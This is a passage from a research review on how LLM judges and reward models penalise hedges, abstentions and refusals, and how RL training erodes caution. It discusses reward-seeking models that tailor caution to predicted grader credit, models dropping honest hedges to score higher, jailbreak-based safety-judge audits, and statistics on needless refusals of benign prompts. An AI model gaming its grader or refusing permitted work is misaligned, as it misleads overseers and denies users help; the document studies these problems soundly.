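With β = 0.1, the odds shift against caution by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. They go from 1:1 to 1:12, and the cautious share falls from 50% to about 8%. A weaker penalty allows a larger shift, and a cautious style that starts out rare can almost vanish:

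| KL penalty β | Final cautious share, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The calculation assumes that every good cautious output has the same 30% chance of rejection. Suppose instead that the grader always rejects a particular 30% of them, such as those that begin with an apology, and a particular 5% of the direct ones, and always accepts the rest. The policy can then stay cautious and drop the apology. At β = 0.1, accepted outputs take almost all the probability, and the cautious share ends at 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. Both graders have a false-negative gap of 25 percentage points, but the first nearly eliminates caution, while the second mainly changes how the policy words it.

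Some developers, such as Zhang, train without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that caution could disappear in that case even under a fair grader. When several kinds of good output earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the same "rich-get-richer" pattern. A drop in caution during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the grader was biased. To test for bias, a developer would have to compare runs that differ only in how they reward caution, as experiments such as TruthRL do for abstention.

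### Training on many kinds of task

Developers usually train a model on many kinds of task, each with its own grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that.

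Based on a toy model, *Physics of RL* similarly hypothesizes that reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough.

If the prediction is right, a bias that many graders share should reduce caution more than a bias found in only one. When a single grader penalizes hedges and the others ignore them, dropping hedges raises scores only on that grader's tasks. But when most graders give abstentions zero, guessing scores better almost everywhere, and varied training would reinforce it. A reward-seeking model poses a different problem, because it might abstain when it predicts credit for doing so and guess when it doesn't. A developer could then infer little about its behavior elsewhere from its caution under a well-designed grader.

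## Experiments that add a hedge and leave the answer unchanged

To test whether a grader penalizes hedges, researchers use matched pairs: they add a hedge to a copy of a finished answer and give both versions to the same grader. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" becomes "I'm not sure, but Canberra is the capital of Australia." If the grader tends to accept the first version and reject the second, the hedge is responsible, because nothing else differs. When all the answers are correct, the difference in rejection rates is called the false-negative gap. Ordinary benchmark scores can't isolate this effect, because if a model hedges mostly on hard questions, its hedged answers will score worse due to more of them being wrong.

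The method depends on adding a hedge without changing the answer, which is harder than it sounds. For example, rewriting "Canberra is the capital" as "It seems unlikely that Canberra is the capital" adds a hedge but also changes the answer.

### EMBER

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* and released it as a two-part benchmark called EMBER.

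The first has 2,000 items, each with a question, a reference answer, and a reply by GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o inserted a phrase of doubt or certainty into each reply. The researchers chose the 20 most common phrases of each type in the output of recent models and used them in proportion to their frequency. They also checked the edited replies by hand and adjusted about 2% of them. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and one version of the reply, and had to mark the reply as correct or incorrect.

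The second part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect output. The judge had to pick the correct one without a reference answer. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first position.

The table shows how often five judges reached the right verdict, in percent. In the last column, only the correct output has a hedge.

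| Judge | Accepts a correct GPT-4 reply: direct | Same reply, hedged | Picks the correct output: both direct | Correct output hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 93.3 | 88.3 |

On the GPT-4 replies, the false-negative gap was 47 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 19 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4-turbo was slightly more likely to accept a reply with a hedge. The gaps were smaller on New Bing's correct replies, at 26 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for GPT-4o.

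Phrases such as "I am confident that" also tended to lower acceptance, though by much less than phrases of doubt did, so these judges weren't simply rewarding confidence. Most of them had the highest acceptance rates for plain statements with no comment on certainty.

Llama-3-8B correctly rejected only 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong replies when they were direct, but 87.2% when they were hedged. Its J, the difference between a grader's acceptance rates for good and bad outputs, fell from 0.42 on direct replies to 0.35 on hedged ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.62. So the hedges made both judges somewhat worse at telling right from wrong, but mainly made them stricter. This strictness is a problem when a judge compares a model that hedges with one that doesn't, but it does little harm if every answer has a hedge. In the pairwise test, hedging both outputs left GPT-4o's accuracy at 93.1% and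 Llama-3-8B's at 78.9%, close to where they started.

Lee and colleagues showed that adding hedges can substantially affect how a judge ranks models. Llama-3-70B rated GPT-4o's outputs above those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added phrases of doubt to GPT-4o's outputs, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Some of EMBER's hedges are questionable, however. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3% of them, "Seems unlikely" 6.7% and "I don't know" 4.4%. A reply that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then provides one contradicts itself, and a judge could reasonably treat it as an abstention. Replies with these three phrases are about a fifth of the hedged replies. Even if Llama-3-8B had rejected all of them, that would explain less than half of its drop. But they could explain GPT-4o's entire drop on the GPT-4 replies,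 in which case its penalty for a mild "I think" might be close to zero.

Two changes to the judge's prompt reduced the bias without removing it: a warning that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" and an instruction to reason before giving a verdict.

People did much better on the same task. Lee and colleagues split nine proficient English speakers into three groups, and each group graded 100 replies in one of the three versions. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain replies and replies with a phrase of certainty, and 87.0% for hedged ones. The graders agreed with each other a little less often about the hedged replies. A hundred items can't rule out a small bias, but a gap as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been visible.

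These graders had a reference answer, so the result only shows that people can ignore a hedge when they know the right answer. It is weak evidence of which answer people prefer when they can't check, and developers often train reward models on those preferences.

### A penalty that disappeared

In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tried to extend EMBER's finding to other languages but got a different result. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each version of a question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in a direct and a hedged form, for a total of 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, which always had the reference answer.

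In a five-question pilot, the judge accepted 95% of the correct direct answers and only 60% of the correct hedged ones, which seemed to confirm the bias. But when Datta and Baitalik read the errors, some of the hedged sentences turned out to be unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, so the judge could plausibly have misread them. They simplified the wording of the templates, added automatic checks, and ran the full benchmark, where the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

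The repair probably isn't the whole reason for the change. The pilot had only 20 correct answers in each style, so it compared just 19 acceptances with 12. The full benchmark also used 320 questions instead of five, and its hedges were mild, such as "I think" and "probably". Still, the pilot shows how easily a badly written hedge can make a judge look biased.

Datta and Baitalik then had the judge compare two answers and either choose the more correct one or declare a tie. Each row of the table covers 1,280 comparisons.

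| Answers compared | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged correct, direct wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, the judge chose the direct one over the hedged one 99.7% of the time, even though it could declare a tie and had accepted nearly all of the same answers when grading them one at a time. It did not avoid ties in general, since it declared them in 89% of the comparisons between two wrong answers. But it chose a wrong direct answer over a correct hedged one only twice.

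This suggests that a hedge can act as a tie-breaker, though the evidence comes from one small judge on short questions. Datta and Baitalik also note that their task favors concise answers that resemble the reference. A judge may prefer "Canberra" to "I think it's Canberra" partly because it matches the reference slightly better.

### Reward models

A reward model normally has no reference answer, and its scores go straight into training, so a bias there has more direct consequences.

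In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) noticed that models became more confident when developers trained them on human preferences. Asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, models trained this way mostly gave scores near the top, while earlier versions of the same models gave a wider spread. To test whether reward models were encouraging this, the researchers added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to identical responses. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, even for responses that the dataset marked as the worse of two.

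Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. One continues to train the reward model on examples where a preferred response should earn more with high confidence and a rejected response should earn more with low confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Here *r* is the reward for the response with its confidence statement removed, *m* is a running average of recent rewards, and *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if its stated confidence is 0.9 and loses 0.8 if it is 0.1. The signs reverse for a response one point below average. Neither method needs an answer key, but both rely on the reward model's preferences as a fair guide to quality.

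Both repairs improved confidence calibration without much loss of accuracy. On the math benchmark GSM8K, for example, the first lowered Llama-3-8B's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73.

A confidence score is not quite a hedge, and those reward models are now old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested ordinary hedging on five reward models, including the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They also stated how a good reward model should rank the four possible outputs, at least on tasks it is capable of judging:

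direct correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong.

So they object to a reward model that lets a hedge outweigh correctness, or that scores a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. They don't object to one that scores a correct answer lower when it has a hedge.

The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, picked the hedged correct answer only 26.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. All five models also preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. Among the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the only exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time.

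Fein and colleagues then removed much of the bias without retraining:

1. They ran the reward model on many answers with and without the hedge, and recorded its internal activations at the end of each one. These form a long list of numbers, *h*, from which the model's last layer computes the reward.
2. They subtracted the average for the direct answers from the average for the hedged ones and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction, *p*, that roughly represents hedging.
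3. When the model graded a new answer, they replaced *h* with *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*. With α = 1, this removes everything in *h* that lies along the hedging direction.
4. The last layer computed the reward from what was left.

The table's first two columns show how many points of accuracy each reward model lost when the correct answer was hedged, before and after this repair. The other two columns show calibration. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model favored and whether it had ranked the right answer first (1 would be perfect). They applied a similar repair here, using directions for the three labels.

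| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge | After repair | Calibration | After repair (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The penalty almost vanished, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. (DeBERTa's small initial loss is no sign of robustness. It is an older model that picks correct answers at about chance on some of these tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose.)

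In 6 of the 20 combinations, the repaired models still scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged one. The repair also sometimes overcorrected. On questions that the reward models got right, they now scored the hedged version of the correct answer above the direct version in roughly a quarter to almost half of cases. Before the repair, most of the models had almost always scored the direct version higher.

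Calibration stayed weak too. At full strength, the repair worsened calibration in both Llama-based models, presumably because it removed information about whether an answer was right. Half strength avoided this, but the best correlation in any setting was only 0.39. A single direction seems to capture the bias against hedging fairly well, but it isn't enough to identify when a hedge is deserved.

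### Judges from 2026

All the LLM judges in EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain date from 2024 or earlier. Two studies from October 2026 test newer ones.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They added phrases such as "It is definitively established that" to the wrong answers and phrases such as "It is possible that" to the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. Warning the judges in advance about the bias toward confident wording raised Gemma and gpt-oss to about 96% and left Claude at 99.0%. Having a judge criticize its first verdict and then decide again worked about as well.

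The study gives no accuracy for the same pairs without the added phrases, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with confidence. TruthfulQA is public and several years old, so the judges may have known many of the answers from training. But confident wording rarely misled Claude Opus 4.6 about facts of this kind. The test can't show whether hedges affect Claude's choice between two equally good answers, because one answer in every pair was wrong.

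In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested judges on a task with no answer key. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more hedged style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six LLM reviewers then scored the versions one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. All six gave the confident versions higher scores more often than the hedged ones. The table shows the results for the three proprietary models.

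| Reviewer | Confident version scores higher | Hedged version scores higher | Same score | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |

The average differences are small, but they can change a decision. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Its average score is very close to that threshold, so the two versions would probably get different decisions less often at other thresholds.

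The two styles differed in emphatic words as well as hedges, so the researchers also changed each separately. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models in the table. Removing the emphatic words had a clear effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

These rewrites are more heavily hedged than anything in the question-answering tests. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. An automatic check of factual consistency scored the hedged versions at 0.895 and the confident ones at 0.965. The hedged versions' score rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed the hedges and emphasis, which suggests that the wording partly caused the lower score, though some of the content may have changed too.

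By the study's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers about the original papers slightly more than the reviewers agreed with each other. Human reviewers may share some of its preference for confident wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues chose to study confidence partly because earlier research found that confident framing can affect how credible people find a scientific claim. But they did not have people review the rewritten papers, so the models' results on those papers can't be compared with human ones.

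Evidence on how the newest judges treat hedging is missing. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and other recent models for nine biases, including preferences for longer answers, fake citations and an emotional tone, but they did not test hedging. The 2026 judges showed little position bias, the tendency to change a verdict when two answers swap places, which was common in older judges. Sensitivity to hedges may have declined too, but we can't infer that from a test of position bias.

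### Why the results differ

The penalty for adding a hedge ranges from nothing to almost half of all correct answers. Wording may matter most when a judge can't otherwise tell whether an answer is correct, which would explain much of that range.

A reference answer can help keep hedges from swaying a judge. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points to hedges in the first part of EMBER, where it had a reference, but 16.5 in the second part, where it had none. When it compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5-turbo on outputs that might both be right or both be wrong, GPT-4o lost 36 points because of the hedges. GPT-4o-mini had a reference throughout, and a hedge overrode the facts in two of its 1,280 comparisons, while this happened routinely with reward models that had no reference. A judge's own knowledge can have the same effect as a reference, which would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on well-known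 misconceptions.

When a judge scores answers one at a time as correct or incorrect, a weak bias may never show in the scores. In a pairwise comparison, the same bias can decide which answer wins. Bias can also affect scores given one at a time if the scale is finer than pass or fail, as the paper reviews and the reward models show.

GPT-4o doesn't fit this account. In EMBER, it lost 19 points when it had a reference and judged one reply at a time, but only 5 when it had no reference and compared two outputs. This may be because some of EMBER's hedges are close to abstentions. A strict judge can mark "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Canberra" as incorrect on its own, but will still choose it over an answer that names Sydney.

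More capable judges tend to be more robust, but there are exceptions. Lee and colleagues conclude that larger judges are more robust, and the results for the two Llama models support this. Yet GPT-4o lost more points than GPT-3.5-turbo on the GPT-4 replies. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, compared 18 judges and reward models on response pairs in which they had made the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. Verdicts changed from right to wrong at a rate of 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 10% to 12% for the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and 17.7% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Prometheus-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, had the highest rate, at 68.4%. Training data also made a large difference. Rates for reward models with about 8 billion parameters ranged from 6.3% to 28.1%, and the two models with the lowest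 rates had been trained on an unusually large and carefully filtered set of preferences.

One of those two was Skywork-Llama-8B, which lost 27 points when hedges were added in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The two results are compatible. Each answer in those tests was a single sentence, so the hedge made up much of the text, and the correct and wrong versions differed only in the option they named. Zhou and colleagues used full responses to real instructions, which gave a reward model many other signs of quality. They also discarded any pair on which a strong judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer agreed with the original human preference after the rewriting. This was meant to remove pairs whose quality had changed, but it would also remove pairs where the assertive wording had fooled Gemini, so their rates for strong judges are probably too low.

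A developer can't apply the penalty measured in one of these studies to another grader, because even the same model can look almost unbiased or badly biased depending on whether it has a reference answer, how long the answers are and how strong the hedge is.

### When the direct version should win

Whether it is a mistake to prefer the direct version of a correct answer depends first on what the judge is asked to decide. Datta and Baitalik's judge had to choose the more correct answer or declare a tie. When both answers were correct, it should have declared a tie, so the 1,276 times it picked one were errors. Those choices would be easier to defend if the prompt had asked which answer was more useful. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia gains nothing from a doubt that turns out to be misplaced, and Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking also puts the direct correct answer first.

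A judge that can't check an answer has another reason to prefer the direct version, because the hedge may be evidence that the answer is wrong. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time when it answers directly and 50% of the time when it says "I'm not sure". But *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' hedges are unreliable indicators of their accuracy. Training on the judge's scores would weaken the evidence further, since a model can learn to leave out "I'm not sure" without learning anything about the question.

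Even when the preference is reasonable for each correct answer, it can still make honest hedging a losing strategy. Suppose that a grader gives 1 for a direct correct answer and 0 for a direct wrong one. A hedge costs *a* points if the answer is correct and gains *b* points if it is wrong. For a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right, hedging has the higher expected score when

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b* > *p*, which simplifies to *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*).

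With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Penalizing hedges on correct answers is useful in this scheme because it discourages needless hedges, but it works only because the grader also gives credit for hedging wrong answers. If *b* is zero or negative, hedging never raises the expected score, however likely the answer is to be wrong.

The experiments mostly found graders of that second kind. GPT-4o-mini usually declared a tie between two wrong answers, but when it chose one, it chose the direct answer 116 times and the hedged answer 30 times. Before they were repaired, the reward models preferred the direct wrong answer in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. A model trained on such scores would score highest by dropping its hedges, whether its answers were right or wrong.

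## Comparisons of automated verdicts on refusals with human labels

Unlike a hedged answer, a refusal contains no answer to check against the facts, so a grader has to recognize that the model declined and then decide whether declining was right for that request. Human labels can test the first judgment fairly directly. The second is harder to test because people may disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

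### How graders recognize a refusal

Phrase matching takes the least compute of any method, and it works well on stock refusals such as "I can't help with that". *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) compared a phrase matcher with a panel of three LLM judges on a sample of 150 biology prompts, and the two agreed 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the phrase matcher missed.

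Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found the same weakness in their own matcher. They gave a small Brazilian-Portuguese model 218 harmful requests, and the matcher detected no refusal in six of the responses. When they read those six, they found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure. This reduced the apparent failure rate of 2.8% to a harmful compliance rate of about 0.5%. Because they read only those six, they would have missed any compliant response that the matcher counted as a refusal.

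When a grader fails to recognize a refusal, the model looks less safe than it is on tests that use harmful requests. On tests that use harmless requests, the other usual kind, the same error hides needless caution and makes the model look more helpful than it is.

Trained classifiers and LLM judges can recognize refusals that no phrase list includes. StrongREJECT's classifier, for example, is a language model fine-tuned to rate a response's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the tester picks a cutoff. An LLM judge usually sorts responses into written categories instead. With either method, someone has to decide which responses count as refusals and which as compliance.

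Suppose a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. A model could decline, give the number of a poison helpline instead, or state a dose with a warning to call a doctor. Only the first is clearly a refusal. The table compares how Weidener and colleagues' benchmark classifies such responses with the scale that human labelers used in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges. All the requests in the audit were harmful, so it counts compliance as harmful.

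| Response | Class in the biology benchmark | Level in the safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Declines openly | Direct refusal | 1 (harmless) |
| Redirects, or answers a safer question | Indirect refusal | 2 (harmless) |
| Answers in part, with caveats | Partial compliance | 3 (harmful) |
| Mostly answers, with doubts or disclaimers | No separate class | 4 (harmful) |
| Answers in full | Compliance | 5 (harmful) |

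Many responses neither fully comply nor directly refuse. Across all the models that Weidener and colleagues tested, the refusal rate was 30.2% when they counted only direct and indirect refusals, and 47.3% when they also counted partial compliance and the few off-topic or empty responses. On the riskiest prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fully complied 16.2% of the time and directly refused 6.4% of the time. Most of its other responses were partial compliance.

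The audit's scale for human labels also has a blurry line between harmless and harmful. Its description of level 2 mentions incomplete information and its description of level 3 mentions incomplete instructions, so two careful labelers could put the same response on opposite sides of that line.

### The March 2026 audit of safety judges

For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers sent harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with several jailbreak methods. They labeled 2,370 of the responses themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. The hired labelers first had to pass a ten-item quiz. The researchers checked 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels on whether a response was harmful.

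People labeled 6,642 responses, all of which StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and judged 5,205 of them (78%) to be harmless. (The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful.) The most common label was level 1, explicit refusal. Some responses with that label may not have been refusals, since the scale has no level for the garbled text that some of the methods produce.

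A refusal of a harmful request is a good output, so a judge that flags one as harmful makes a false negative in the terms used in earlier sections. In the paper's terms, the same error is a false positive, because "positive" there means harmful.

StrongREJECT doesn't necessarily misread 78% of refusals. One of the attack methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and most attempts fail. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000, 10,000 refusals would produce about ten false alarms. Safety tests often count a request as a success for the attacker if the judge flags even one attempt, so a model that refused all 10,000 times would almost certainly fail.

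The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark. They used a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% in the main text and 53% in a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the cutoff didn't help much, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

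These results are worse than the high agreement with humans that developers of such judges have reported, but both can be true. The audit left out every response that StrongREJECT rated safe, which removed most of the easy refusals. If a judge labeled 9,500 plain refusals correctly and was 57% accurate on 500 difficult responses, its overall accuracy would be 97.9%. The audit shows that these judges do poorly on responses StrongREJECT has already flagged, but it doesn't measure how often they misjudge ordinary refusals.

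Some of the disagreement may also come from the labelers' rule, which counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never work. A judge that requires usable content could mark such a response as not harmful without misreading it.

The paper breaks accuracy down by method, target model, requested behavior and type of harm. It gives no separate error rates for explicit refusals, redirections and caveated answers, so we can't calculate a false-negative gap for any of them. It also compares the judges' scores with the five human levels and finds no consistent relationship. Responses that people rated as full compliance did not reliably score higher than those rated as refusals.

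Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some requested behaviors, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. LLM panels often rely on majority votes to cancel out individual errors, but these judges' errors overlapped. When the researchers tested each judge on responses that the other three had all misjudged, three of the four had accuracies between 17% and 30%, compared with between 51% and 59% overall.

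As a partial remedy, the researchers propose testing models on the 41 behaviors that judges graded most accurately, where accuracy averaged 70%. But they chose those behaviors using the same accuracy results, so accuracy on new responses would probably be lower.

### Why refusal rates misrank models on biology prompts

Even if a grader recognizes every refusal, a model's refusal rate doesn't show whether it refuses the right requests. Weidener and colleagues tested this with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set poses the same kind of task for a benign, a borderline and a high-risk ("dual-use") biological target. They ran every prompt five times on each of 19 models.

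To measure how well a model distinguishes the risk levels, they subtract its refusal rate on benign prompts from its refusal rate on dual-use prompts. This difference is Youden's J, which has the same form as the J for noisy graders. It is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often. The table shows results for six of the models.

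| Model | Refuses, all prompts | Refuses, benign | Refuses, dual-use | J, dual-use prompts | J, clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
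| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between risk levels. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, mostly because it refused more benign prompts. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals did not improve safety at that level.

J still depends on which refusals are warranted. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research context, so a model that answers some of them isn't necessarily making a mistake. In the last column of the table, 15 clearly harmful requests replace these prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of them, and its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Weidener and colleagues consider the dual-use version more relevant to biosecurity, but acknowledge that experts would have to review the borderline prompts to tell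 good refusals from needless ones.

The LLM judges are a smaller source of uncertainty. In the main test, three judges classified each response by majority vote. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's α = 0.887, where 1 is perfect). But this measures the judges' agreement with each other, not with people, and the March audit shows how much the two can differ.

The three judges each gave a different label to 257 of 12,684 responses. Weidener and colleagues argue that this couldn't have affected the refusal rate, because the final label was a refusal or non-response in 256 of those cases. I don't think that follows, because their rule for three-way ties picks the most restrictive label. Only two of the five classes count as complying, so any three different labels must include a refusal or a non-response. The rule would have produced this result even if two of the judges thought the model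 had complied. These cases make up only 2% of responses, though, so they could barely change the rankings.

A side test shows that a single judge can fail badly. The researchers gave five of the models 36 prompts under four system prompts. Some of the original judges were unavailable, so the researchers used a different panel of three. One judge, Writer's Palmyra X5, labeled 1,335 of 2,298 responses (58.1%) "non-responsive", compared with 17.3% and 10.5% for the other two. The researchers inspected the responses Palmyra had mislabeled and found long technical answers.

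A majority vote offers limited protection from this error. One judge's mistaken "non-responsive" label becomes the verdict if another judge makes the same mistake, or if all three judges disagree, because ties go to the most restrictive label. Weidener and colleagues stopped counting non-responses as refusals in the side test because including them inflated the refusal rates of models from companies other than Anthropic. They caught the error because one judge's totals differed so much from the others', a comparison that a developer with only one judge could not have made.

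### Judges that decline to give a verdict

LLM judges can also refuse to give a verdict. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on the same items under differently worded instructions. One task was to decide which of two passages about COVID-19 was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined.

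Sonnet's 1,000 calls produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 replies the program couldn't interpret. If the program had treated refusals as formatting errors, Sonnet's error rate would have appeared to be 41.7%. The rate was 22.4% among the calls it didn't refuse, which is still high. Providers mark refusals in different ways, so a program written for one provider's marker can count refusals by another provider's judge as formatting errors.

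Leaving out the refused items creates a different problem, because they are rarely a random sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often Sonnet gave the same verdict under two sets of instructions. Refusals left this unknown for 130 of 500 pairs, so Sonnet's consistency could be anywhere from 48.6% to 74.6%, depending on the verdicts it would have given.

Menezes and colleagues found a more regular pattern of refusals when they used Claude to score responses from 1 to 10. One category of their test had six safety prompts, and Claude refused to score responses to two of them, regardless of their content. The provider's software returns such refusals as normal replies, not errors. The average therefore covered only four of the six prompts, and nothing in the results showed this. They found the same problem in all eight of the project's earlier reports that used the test.

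The missing scores could change the ranking. The researchers' model averaged 9.00 on the four scored prompts, and a rival averaged 9.75. With scores from 1 to 10 on the other two prompts, the six-prompt average could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 for the researchers' model and from 6.8 to 9.8 for the rival. But both models are missing scores on the same two prompts, so the comparison doesn't favor either one.

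A model's average score would be too high if the judge declined to score harmful responses but scored all the others. For example, a model that earns 9 points for each of four good refusals and 1 point for each of two harmful answers should average 6.3, but it averages 9.0 if the judge won't score the harmful answers. Counting each missing verdict as a zero could instead penalize a model for a good refusal that the judge did not score. Menezes and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's refusals for each item alongside the average score.

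### Training rewards that discourage needless refusals

Some designers use training rewards to reduce needless refusals. The judge in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* picks the safer and more appropriate of two attempts, so a needless refusal can lose to an attempt that completes the task safely. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a tool for refusing and a prompt that encouraged safety checks, both models went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing over 90%, but GPT-4o also began to refuse 19% of benign tasks and GPT-5 began to refuse 24%. A judge that always accepted refusals would not discourage models from refusing benign tasks.

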